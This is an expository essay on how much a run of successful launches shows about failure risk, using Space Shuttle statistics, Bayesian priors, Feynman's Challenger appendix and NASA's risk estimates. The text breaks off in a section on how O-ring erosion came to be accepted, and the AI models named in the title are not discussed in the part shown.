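# Past successful flights as evidence of safety: Challenger, Columbia and successive AI models

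## What a run of successful launches implies about the chance of failure

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and two of them ended with the loss of the vehicle and everyone aboard. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, after the program had flown 24 missions without a loss. Columbia broke apart on the way back to Earth in February 2003, after another 87 missions without a loss. Hot gas leaking through a joint in a solid rocket booster destroyed Challenger, and a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank fatally damaged Columbia's wing. In both cases NASA had already seen the fault, had flown with it safely, and had taken those safe flights as evidence that it was tolerable, which is an argument from past success. If the flights resemble one another closely enough, we can calculate fairly exactly how much evidence such a run provides,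 and 24 flights provide little.

### The highest risk a clean record leaves open

In this section, a flight is clean if the crew and vehicle came back, even if engineers later found damage. Let p be the chance that any one flight ends in a loss, and n the number of clean flights so far. Assume for now that p is the same on every flight and that no flight's outcome affects another's. The probability that a single flight is clean is then 1 − p, and the probability that n in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n.

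The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Statisticians usually report a 95% upper bound, which is the value of p at which a clean run of this length would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

where 0.05^(1/n) is the nth root of 0.05. With n = 24 the root is 0.883 and the bound is 11.7%. A Shuttle that would destroy itself about once in every eight or nine flights was, in other words, still just compatible with the record on the morning of Challenger's last launch.

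The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for longer runs the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the "rule of three". Medical researchers often use it. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) urged surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths to use it. None of the published series that Eypasch checked contained a major vascular injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, yet the upper bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the number of patients in the series.

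| Clean flights in a row (n) | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three, 3/n | Laplace's estimate, 1/(n + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 1 in 12 |
| 24 (before Challenger) | 11.7% | 12.5% | 1 in 26 |
| 87 (between the accidents) | 3.4% | 3.4% | 1 in 89 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1 in 301 |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 1 in 299,574 |

The bottom rows show how many successful flights in a row are needed to support a given claim about risk. Supporting a claim that the risk is no higher than 1 in 100 takes 299, more than twice as many flights as the Shuttle ever made. For 1 in 100,000, a figure that NASA management put forward, it takes about 300,000. NASA launched nine Shuttles in 1985, and at that rate 300,000 flights would have taken about 33,000 years.

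The 95% confidence level means that someone who computes such bounds for many different systems will set them below the true risk at most about one time in 20. It doesn't make 11.7% a best guess at the Shuttle's risk in 1986. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects to using 3/n as an estimate because the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such figures. A total for a whole vehicle, calculated from the bounds for its parts, would be far more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests.

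### Laplace's estimate for the next flight

The usual starting point for a best guess is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. The rule assumes that before the first flight, every value of p, the chance of loss per flight, is equally plausible between 0 and 1. After n flights without a loss, it weights each value by (1 − p)^n, the probability of n safe flights at that value, and takes the weighted average of p. This average is the integral of p(1 − p)^n divided by the integral of (1 − p)^n, both from 0 to 1, which simplifies to 1/(n + 2). With k losses among n flights, the estimate becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if the record contained two extra flights, one lost and one safe.

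After 24 flights without a loss, the Laplace estimate of the chance of losing the next one is 1 in 26, or 3.8%. Dividing losses by flights would give zero, which is not a believable risk for a rocket. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the Laplace estimate as a common approach in safety applications and as generally more robust than the raw fraction.

The rule gives a 1 in 89 chance of losing the next flight after the 87 successful ones between the accidents. This calculation restarts the count after Challenger, on the theory that NASA's redesigned boosters made the Shuttle a different vehicle. Including the earlier flights, with their one loss, raises the estimate before Columbia's last flight to 2/114, or 1 in 57, and the arithmetic alone can't show which estimate is right.

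By the same reasoning, after n clean flights the chance that the next m will all be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of doubling a clean run is always about a half. In January 1986 the chance of another 24 clean flights was 25/49, or 51%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the counterpart for software that runs continuously. After a failure-free period of any length, an observer with no other information should give even odds that the program will run as long again before it fails, so the observer must see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more.

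People sometimes take the rule of three to mean that, after n flights without a loss, at most three losses will occur in the next n flights. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that three is a limit on the average number of losses, and that the actual number varies around that average. They propose a "rule of four" for the actual number.

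### Weighing two claimed risks against each other

People in the shuttle program already held definite and very different views about the chance of failure, so they weren't starting from the ignorance that Laplace assumed. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found estimates ranging from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among management. The useful question is how far 24 successful flights should have moved anyone from one estimate toward the other.

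The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed record if that hypothesis is true. If the risk of failure was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successful flights was 0.99^24, or 0.79. If it was management's figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance was 0.9998. The whole record up to January 1986 therefore favored management's figure by 1.27 to 1. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before the first launch should have ended up 56% confident in the lower one. A run of 87 successful flights raises the ratio only to 2.4, and it takes about 230 to reach 10.

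A loss has probability 0.01 under the engineers' hypothesis and 0.00001 under the other, so one accident favors the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1. Including the 24 earlier successes lowers the ratio only to 786 to 1 for all 25 flights. Successes change the odds so little because both hypotheses predict success nearly every time.

Much higher risks are also consistent with the record. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, a run of 24 clean flights still happens 8% of the time, and a later estimate of the Shuttle's early risk is close to that. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's late risk model of the Shuttle, which drew on 30 years of flight experience, to estimate the risk at earlier points in the program. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report the result for the first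 flight as about 1 in 12, and Hamlin found no appreciable improvement over the first 25. A constant risk of 1 in 12 would produce 24 clean flights, the record before Challenger, about 12% of the time. The model includes what NASA learned from both accidents, so it doesn't independently confirm the higher estimates, but it does show that a risk of this size is compatible with a clean record.

A clean run may feel persuasive partly because of what people compare it with. *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, describes an old result from Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys. It compares the hypothesis "this never fails" with an alternative that spreads belief evenly over every failure rate from 0 to 1. After n successes, the evidence favors "never fails" by n + 1 to 1. For the Shuttle's 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident,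 that is 25 to 1. This sounds impressive, but the alternative puts half its belief on failure rates above 50%, which the first few launches had already made wildly implausible. The hypothesis of a 1 in 100 risk beats the same alternative by almost 20 to 1. The flights ruled out a failure rate as high as one in two, but did little to settle the dispute between engineers and managers.

Troubles and near failures are also evidence about the risk. Feynman argued that if the risk really were 1 in 100,000, NASA would see nothing but perfect flights, while a much larger riswould produce troubles and near failures within a reasonable number of launches. The Shuttle's flights had shown such troubles. A count of successful flights omits them, although they were the part of the record best able to distinguish the two levels of risk.

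### What people believed before the first flight

Laplace's even spread of belief is an example of a prior, the distribution of belief over p that someone holds before seeing the data. The choice of prior hardly affects the estimate of p when hundreds of failures are on record, but it can determine the estimate when there are none.

The Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), is a convenient prior because it acts like a record of *a* losses in *a* + *b* earlier flights. After *n* flights without a loss, it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), and the estimated risk is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), are both standard ways of expressing ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that such supposedly neutral priors give very different estimates when there have been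 no failures, and concludes that they aren't neutral in this case. For the Shuttle, the formulas give these estimates:

| Belief before the first flight | Estimated risk at the start | After 24 clean flights | After 24 clean flights and one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 13.5 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 17 |
| Record of solid rockets, Beta(1, 24) | 1 in 25 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 25 |
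| Management's figure held firmly, Beta(1, 99,999) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,024 | 1 in 50,000 |

The third row uses experience with other rockets. Feynman cited the range safety officer's count of 121 failures among nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, and thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 reasonable for mature designs. After the accident, a National Research Council panel used the same figure. *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, by the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, used a baseline of 1 in 25 because the Shuttle had two solid boosters, and said an analyst should argue up or down from there.

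In the fourth row, the estimate barely changes after clean flights, and even a disaster only doubles it, because this prior gives practically no weight to risks as large as 1 in 100. Someone who holds this prior can't cite the 24 clean flights as support for their confidence, because they had all of it before the first flight. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example, in which someone who claims a median of a million hours to failure after a thousand hours of testing essentially has to have believed in the million hours beforehand.

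Relying on a very strong prior can be legitimate. Littlewood and Strigini accept such priors if they have a scientific foundation. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck and Niemi, 2022) names two sources that could supply one, the physics of how a part fails and earlier experience with the same failure mode in the same material.

Winkler and colleagues work through a medical example in which prior knowledge should clearly be used. An established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has been given to 167 patients, and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate, though there is no particular reason to suspect that the new agent is so much worse. A prior centered on the old agent's rate, with 95% of its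 weight below five times that rate, lowers the upper limit to 0.11%. The limit falls by a factor of sixteen even though the prior carries only as much information as 28 patients would.

NASA's managers could not have defended their figure on such grounds. The record of earlier rockets suggested a higher chance of failure, and the physics did not support their figure either. The boosters' joints relied on O-rings, rubber rings that seal in the hot gas, and engineers had found rings partly burned away after some flights. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode. Once hardware stops behaving as designed, the design no longer justifies a strong prior.

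Even a manager who was nearly certain of the 1 in 100,000 figure should have quoted a much higher risk. Suppose the manager was 99% sure of that figure and gave the remaining 1% to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. The overall chance of a loss is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 9,100. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Twenty-four clean flights lower it only to about 1 in 11,300, and a single loss after them would make the manager 89% sure that the engineers were right. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that if they were rewriting it they would stress this kind of uncertainty, about whether the assumptions behind a claim hold.

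Winkler and colleagues argue that choosing the most pessimistic prior can lead to underestimating a risk. Their example comes from one author's family. A newborn tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening program that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. Using the rule of three's upper bound, a pessimistic figure for the false-alarm rate, gives the child a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using their best estimate of the rate gives 5.3%. They recommend reporting the whole distribution.

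A different answer, common in work on safety-critical software, is to assume less. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a method in which the assessor states only a few beliefs that can be supported by evidence. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system. The conclusion may be weak, but it doesn't rest on unsupported certainty.

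### When the flights are not alike

All of these calculations depend on the flights being exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change the probabilities. If 24 flights succeed and one fails, for example, the failure was as likely to come third as last. The flights are independent only once p is fixed. While p is unknown, each successful flight raises confidence in the next because it is evidence about the risk they share. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), which applies the method to software, takes the simple approach of assuming an equal chance of failure on every run. That assumption needs to be justified when the vehicle changes between flights.

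When flights are positively linked, a clean run is generally less informative than its length suggests. Suppose the 24 flights had come in six batches of four, and something common to each batch, such as a production lot of seals, decided whether the whole batch survived. NASA would then have run only six trials, and the upper bound on the chance of a batch failing would be 39%. Real dependence is seldom so complete. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lets successive outcomes depend on one another and proves which priors then give the lowest confidence in a bound on the chance of failure.

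If the risk varies from flight to flight, the 95% bound limits only the average risk of the flights already made. It applies to the next flight only if that flight is no more dangerous than the average. After a hardware change, it is more cautious to count only the flights since the change, which can raise the bound sharply. Benjamin and colleagues report that a new way of applying insulating foam to the Shuttle's external fuel tank, introduced with the mission STS-88 in 1998, led to many more debris strikes and raised the risk of losing the crew by about 80%. Only 20 of the 87 successful flights between the two accidents came after that change. The bound for those 20 flights is 13.9%, about four times the 3.4% for all 87.

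Counting only flights under similar conditions can shrink the number further. The coldest booster joint on any flight before Challenger's last had been at 53°F, and the forecast for that launch was 31°F, so there were no earlier flights at such temperatures. With n = 0, the upper bound is 100% and Laplace's rule gives 1 in 2, the mean of the uniform prior. Any better estimate had to come from physics or from extrapolating from the warmer flights.

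The committee's own analysis of the joints also had too little data on one part, the second O-ring that each joint had in case the first failed. No second ring had ever failed in flight, but hot gas had damaged one only twice, and the committee noted that this was nothing like 1,000 successes without a failure. Two successes put the upper bound on the chance of failure at 78%. The committee therefore treated the chance that a damaged second ring would fail as unknown, and calculated the risk to the mission for each possible value. If that chance was 1 in 4, the 90% interval for the chance of a joint failure on the cold launch ran from 1% to nearly 12%.

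Change can also make a vehicle safer, and analysts can model this. Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, studied a rocket that had flown 18 successful missions and then failed once. If reliability is constant, only the totals matter, and Laplace's rule gives the next flight a 90.5% chance of success. They let the failure rate rise or fall with each launch, so the order mattered too. From the flight data alone, reliability appeared to be declining slightly, because the failure had come last. Experience with other launch vehicles suggested steady improvement, and with so few flights this prior outweighed the data. The model gave the next flight a 93.8% chance of success. Every launch until flight 129 would have had to succeed for the estimate to reach 99.3%, the level they thought necessary for NASA's crew safety target.

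An apparently defective steel strut in the failed Falcon 9 broke at about a fifth of the load it should have carried. SpaceX had used the same kind of strut on all 18 successful flights.

A growth model suits a vehicle when people are finding and removing the causes of failure. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps rather than along a smooth curve, and that it sometimes rose, as when the program traded safety margin for performance. The risk stayed roughly level through the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main sources of danger. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger then cut it by about 40%.

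## Managers' and engineers' estimates of the risk

Feynman is the source of both risk estimates, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. The Shuttle's successful flights provided little evidence for choosing between them. At the lower risk, he noted, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Neither figure came from a survey of NASA's staff. The higher one rests on a count of failed rockets and a few engineers' judgments. The origin of the lower one is less clear, and it seems nobody ever calculated it.

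### From failed rockets to 1 in 100

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the Shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground controllers could destroy it if it was falling toward a city. Feynman (1987) said in a lecture that senior people at NASA wanted no charges because they considered the Shuttle too safe to ever fall on one. Ullian found that about 1 in 25 flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed and estimated the danger from the Shuttle at about 1 in 100, which was enough to justify the charges, while NASA's estimate was 1 in 100,000.

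In the appendix, Feynman adjusted Ullian's count. Some of the failures happened on the first few flights of new designs, when engineers were still finding and fixing mistakes, so he preferred 1 in 50 for mature rockets. Special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach with the technology of the time. He doubled these rates for the Shuttle because it had two boosters. A rate of 1 in 100 per booster therefore means a 1 in 50 chance of losing the Shuttle to its boosters alone, which is rather worse than the engineers' headline figure. Feynman concluded that the risk was "of the order of a percent" and that it was difficult to be more accurate.

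The adjustments are judgments, and someone else could reasonably have made them two or three times larger. Reaching 1 in 100,000 requires adjusting by a factor in the thousands, which NASA justified on the grounds that the Shuttle carried people. Feynman found this argument in a February 1985 safety analysis by the Johnson Space Center, NASA's center for human spaceflight. The analysis concerned planetary missions whose power supplies contained plutonium that a launch accident might scatter. According to the analysis, the probability of success for a manned vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

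The analysis also said that manned programs had been so successful that they had developed a different philosophy from unmanned ones, relying on "engineering judgment" where unmanned programs used numerical probabilities. Feynman pointed out that NASA was being inconsistent, because it would not use the historical record to estimate reliability, as Ullian had done, yet cited that record to justify its refusal. He also asked why, if judgment was to replace numbers, the engineers' judgment differed so much from management's.

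The flight history NASA cited was also short. From the first Mercury flight to the date of the analysis, the agency had launched people into space 46 times without losing a crew in flight. Even on the generous assumption that all 46 flights were alike, the 95% upper bound on the risk of losing a crew is 6.3% per flight, or about 1 in 16.

### Four estimates for the main engines

To find out whether the disagreement was limited to the boosters, Feynman asked at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the Shuttle's propulsion, whether engineers and managers also saw the main engines differently. A middle manager named Lovingood said of course not. Feynman then asked Lovingood and three engineers to write down the chance that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote roughly 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that the chance could not be quantified. When Feynman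 pressed for a number, Lovingood said 100 percent confidence, then 100 percent "minus epsilon", and finally gave epsilon as 1 in 100,000.

The appendix gives four estimates for the engines:

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
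| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman also made his own rough estimate. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine fires for about 500 seconds on a mission, so one surprise in 250,000 seconds is a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The Shuttle had three engines, which raises the risk, but the crew could abort with two and the vehicle might contain the damage from some failures, which lowers it. Feynman concluded that he couldn't put the risk from unknown problems below 1 in 500, and that known but unsolved problems added to that risk. His guess was mild, since serious failures in the second half of the record had come at six times the rate he assumed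 for the future, though most of the running time was on test stands and not every serious failure would have destroyed a Shuttle.

These estimates don't divide neatly between engineers and managers. Rocketdyne's engineers gave a figure within a factor of ten of management's and more than thirty times as optimistic as that of Marshall's engineers. The written poll is weak evidence of what NASA engineers in general believed, because it covered only three engineers and one manager and concerned only the engines. Its result is also slightly uncertain, since the Marshall engineers' figure is 1 in 300 in the appendix and about 1 in 200 in the lecture. Other evidence fits a division by method better. People who started from actual failures got figures between about 1 in 1,000 and a few in 100, whoever employed them, while people who started from the care taken in the design got much lower ones.

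### How NASA gave up calculating the risk

NASA tried numerical risk estimates during the Apollo program. According to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the estimated chance of success was below 5 percent. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, gave Congress a similar account in March 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* quotes him as saying that the results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study".

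NASA had good grounds for thinking that the Apollo estimate of a 5 percent chance of success was wrong. Six of the seven missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded, and if each had a 5 percent chance, the probability of a record at least that good would have been about 1 in 10 million. A short run of successes can discredit an estimate that failure is nearly certain, even though it is too short to show whether the risk of failure is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

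Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, trace the error to the inputs. The Apollo analysts deliberately used cautious failure rates for the parts instead of average ones, and the overestimates compounded across the parts. For example, if a spacecraft has 100 critical parts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, it fails on about 1% of flights. An analyst who enters a cautious 1 in 100 for every part will calculate a failure rate of 63%. NASA could have corrected the inputs but instead turned away from the method. A few years later, Paté-Cornell and Dillon write, people were quoting failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million per flight without much justification.

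The Shuttle program assessed risk mainly by a qualitative method. Engineers listed the ways each part could fail and the worst possible result of each failure, and they put parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle on a Critical Items List. The list did not show how likely those failures were. A single critical part that almost never fails may be less dangerous than several backup parts that fail often and tend to fail together.

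Jones considers NASA's abandonment of risk analysis the fundamental cause of the Challenger accident, because it allowed designers to place the crew beside the rockets with no means of escape. This probably overstates its effect, since Jones also describes pressure on NASA to promise cheap and frequent launches, which would have pushed the design in the same direction whatever an analysis had found.

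### Estimates made before 1986

NASA had to estimate the risk of launch failure numerically for shuttle flights carrying plutonium. In *The Space Shuttle*, Jones draws on Bell and Esch (1989) to describe three studies from before the accident. The first found that solid-fuel boosters had failed on about 1 launch in 40, but NASA used "engineering judgment" to assume a rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. In the second, reviewers for the Air Force objected that the first study had collected failure data and then disregarded it, apparently on the sponsor's instructions, without giving a quantitative justification for the figures used instead. They thought the boosters' track record suggested a rate of around 1 in 100. The third study, by the Johnson Space Center, put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

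Paté-Cornell and Dillon similarly report that the early studies had small budgets and that NASA required the analysts to treat its own experts' opinions as data. One of those opinions was an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for booster failure, which had no formal analysis behind it. As a result, the analysts estimated the chance of losing the crew and vehicle at one in several thousand.

Other analysts estimated a much higher risk. Benjamin and colleagues list an estimate of 1 in 35 by Weatherwax, who worked on the problem with Colglazier, and one of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 by Wiggins, apparently from the first study that Jones describes. The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, a federal board that assessed launches with radioactive payloads for the White House, put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, based on the failure rates of 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches. The panel's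 figure is a tenth of the rate Feynman thought achievable with special care, so the panel must have excluded many kinds of failure or given the Shuttle a lot of credit for better design. Even so, Colonel John Joyce, one of its chairmen, testified that "we couldn't stretch the historical data" far enough to reach NASA's number. The panel and NASA were apparently still arguing when Challenger was lost.

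According to the Los Angeles Times, Silveira's objection to the panel was that the calculation relied on old rockets and ignored advances in design and the extra safety margins of rockets built to carry people. This kind of objection is reasonable, and Feynman made similar allowances when he went from 1 in 25 to 1 in 100. But NASA had no evidence that its improvements reduced the risk by another factor of 1,000.

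### Whether managers believed their figure

Feynman considered two explanations for management's estimate. NASA might have been assuring the government of its perfection to keep its funding, or its managers might have sincerely believed the figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. In the lecture he offered a theory combining the two. After the Moon landings, NASA had to persuade Congress to pay for a new project, so it exaggerated how cheap the Shuttle would be and how often it could fly. Its leaders then preferred not to hear about difficulties, because ignorance let them make their case to Congress more honestly. Feynman called this only a theory and said many people had told him it was wrong.

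Silveira's testimony suggests another possibility, that people at NASA mistook a target for an estimate. He described 1 in 100,000 as a "design objective", which NASA set by engineering judgment, and said that the boosters had been built to that level. But a vehicle built to meet an objective may still fall short of it. This confusion could have arisen without anyone lying or calculating the risk, if people passed the number along without saying whether it was a target or an estimate. The ambiguous "necessarily" in the 1985 analysis fits this reading, and so does the fact that Lovingood at first declined to give a number. However, Silveira testified after the accident, when it was convenient to call the figure an objective.

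People also used the 1 in 100,000 figure for different things. The Johnson analysis used it for a booster failure, Lovingood for the engines, and the officials who argued with Ullian for the whole Shuttle. These can't all be right, because if each of the two boosters had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing and the engines together had the same, the total would be about 1 in 33,000 before counting any other failure. People using the figure as a real estimate would probably have noticed the inconsistency.

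Some managers acted on the estimated risk of 1 in 100,000. They cited it when arguing against the explosive charges, and NASA put a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, on Challenger, which Feynman took as encouragement to ordinary citizens to fly as if the Shuttle were an airliner. Most likely, managers sincerely believed the Shuttle was very safe and used the figure to express this confidence.

### Risk assessments after Challenger

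NASA returned to numerical methods after the accident. A probabilistic risk assessment estimates the risk of a catastrophe from the sequences of events that could lead to it. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Boyer, 2017) uses the example of a leak of hydrazine, a toxic and flammable fuel. The analyst asks whether the crew or the sensors detect the leak, whether a valve isolates it, and whether the fuel damages electronics that the vehicle needs to fly. Each answer is a branch in an "event tree", and some branches end in the loss of the spacecraft. To find the probability of a branch, the analyst builds a "fault tree" of the component failures that would cause it, such as a broken valve or two sensors failing for the same reason. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the results for the paths that end in the loss of the spacecraft to get the total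 risk.

| Estimate for the Shuttle | Chance of loss per flight | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Study for the Galileo probe, launched in 1989 (ascent only) | 1 in 78 (median) | Paté-Cornell and Dillon |
| First attempt to cover a whole mission, 1995 | 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 | Paté-Cornell and Dillon |
| Limited assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 | Benjamin and colleagues |

Around the time of the Columbia accident, NASA put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 145 per mission, according to Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary*. The commentary calculated that, at this risk, NASA had a roughly 55% chance of losing at least one Shuttle in 113 missions. So by 2003 NASA had stopped claiming anything like 1 in 100,000. But its estimates of the risk had fallen during the 1990s, and the lowest dates from the late 1990s, at about the time when the change in foam application was raising the real risk.

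*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, describes the fullest of these models. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts, analysts and others had contributed to the model, which gave a risk of 1 in 85 per mission, with a 90% range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. The largest danger was a strike by a micrometeoroid or orbital debris, at 1 in 277, followed by a catastrophic main engine failure, at 1 in 652, and debris shed during ascent, at 1 in 840. The estimated risk of a catastrophic failure of the solid rocket motors had fallen to 1 in 1,530.

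Hamlin and colleagues note that the model's estimate of 1 in 85 agrees well with the actual record of two losses in 129 missions, or 1 in 65. This agreement supports the estimate less than it appears to, because the record averages over nearly three decades in which NASA redesigned the boosters and changed the external tank, while the model describes the vehicle as it was in 2009.

### Looking back at the first flights

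Hamlin put the vehicle's earlier design features back into NASA's risk model from late in the program and recalculated the risk at significant points in the program. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, repeats the results reported by the newspaper *Florida Today*. The estimated risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. By the end of the program it was 1 in 90.

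Ejection seats, which NASA did not keep on later flights, may explain why the study's estimate of the risk on the first flight, 1 in 12, was somewhat lower. Orr (2015) lists one of that flight's main risks in the study as a software error during ascent followed by the failure of the ejection seats to save the crew, so the model evidently included some chance that the seats would work.

The large drops in risk came after an accident had exposed a major danger. The changes after Columbia, for instance, cut the risk by about 35%, according to Benjamin and colleagues.

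On these figures, the engineers were also far too optimistic. If the risk before Challenger was 1 in 10, their estimate of 1 in 100 was too low by a factor of 10, and management's by a factor of 10,000. Weatherwax's estimate of 1 in 35 was closer than either. The historical failure rate of rockets was closer too. Benjamin and colleagues cite 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or about 1 in 11. The engineers' warnings were still valuable, since even a risk of 1 in 100 was enough to justify acting on them.

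The model reflects hindsight about both accidents, which is one reason not to treat 1 in 10 as the true risk. The flight record is another. At the reported risks, NASA should have expected to lose 2.6 Shuttles in the first 25 flights, but it lost one. The chance of losing one or none would have been about one in four, so the record is consistent with the model, though a somewhat lower risk would fit it better.

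John Shannon, then the Shuttle program's manager, said of the results that "there was no way to know at the time". This is fair for the exact figure. Benjamin and colleagues estimated what a detailed assessment would have found just before Challenger's last flight, without knowing what the two accidents later revealed. It would have put the risk at about a fifth of its actual level, or around 1 in 50 if the actual risk was 1 in 10. NASA could therefore have known, with methods it had chosen not to use, that the danger was at least as great as its engineers feared. Paté-Cornell and Dillon also cite work by Kaplan showing that a Bayesian analysis of the near misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher risk than NASA's official estimate.

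### Risks that a model leaves out

The factor of five comes from what Benjamin and colleagues call unknown or underappreciated risks. A fault tree works well for a failed valve or pump, because engineers know what the part does and what depends on it. In both Shuttle accidents, one part of the vehicle damaged another in a way unrelated to how the parts were meant to work together. Hot gas from a booster joint reached Challenger's external tank, and foam from Columbia's tank hit its wing. Testing the parts separately is unlikely to reveal such interactions, and flight tests of the whole vehicle are too expensive to repeat often enough.

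Risk has also exceeded estimates for nuclear reactors and some other rockets. The first modern risk assessment of reactors, in the 1970s, predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By 2014 there had been three in about 15,000 years, a rate four times as high. The total risk of early Atlas rockets was about 3 times the known risk, and that of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets about 10 times. The Delta rocket had almost no such gap, because its designers started from the Thor, which had failed on five of its ten launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. According to Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, new rockets tend to fail more often than assessments predict because analysts usually model a mature vehicle, from which testing and flight have already removed many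 of the early causes of failure.

Analysts chose to leave out other risks. The 1995 assessment included micrometeoroid penetration only for the heat shield's tiles, but in 2009 strikes by micrometeoroids and orbital debris ranked first among the risks. The 2009 model excluded spacewalks, hazards from the payload and most work on the ground.

Mistakes by organizations are harder still to include. Unlike an O-ring's failure to seal, a decision by managers to fly again after seeing a damaged O-ring has no obvious place in a fault tree. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding reviewed more than 50 failures and other serious incidents, mostly of rockets and spacecraft. They found that the causes were mainly human, such as inadequate testing and undetected engineering errors, rather than faulty hardware.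 They attribute much of the optimism in earlier assessments of the Shuttle to neglecting such causes. In the method they propose, experts score a program's weaknesses. In its one test, on the Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage, the method predicted a failure rate of 4.5% against an actual 6.7%. The total was reasonably close, but the scores for the underlying causes were often far off.

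## How O-ring erosion came to be accepted

NASA left an unusually full record of its repeated decisions to fly with damaged O-rings. Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, designed their joints on the assumption that hot gas would never touch the rings. By the summer of 1985, gas had burned more than halfway through one ring, and NASA kept flying. By then, managers had loosened the standard for a safe joint several times, usually soon after engineers found worse damage.

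### The joint that opened

The boosters reached the launch site in segments, and crews joined the segments by fitting the rim of one into a groove on the next. Each of these field joints had two O-rings around it, each about 0.28 inch thick, with the primary nearer the hot gas and the secondary behind it. Putty was supposed to keep the gas away from both. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to push the metal parts together and squeeze the rings tighter.

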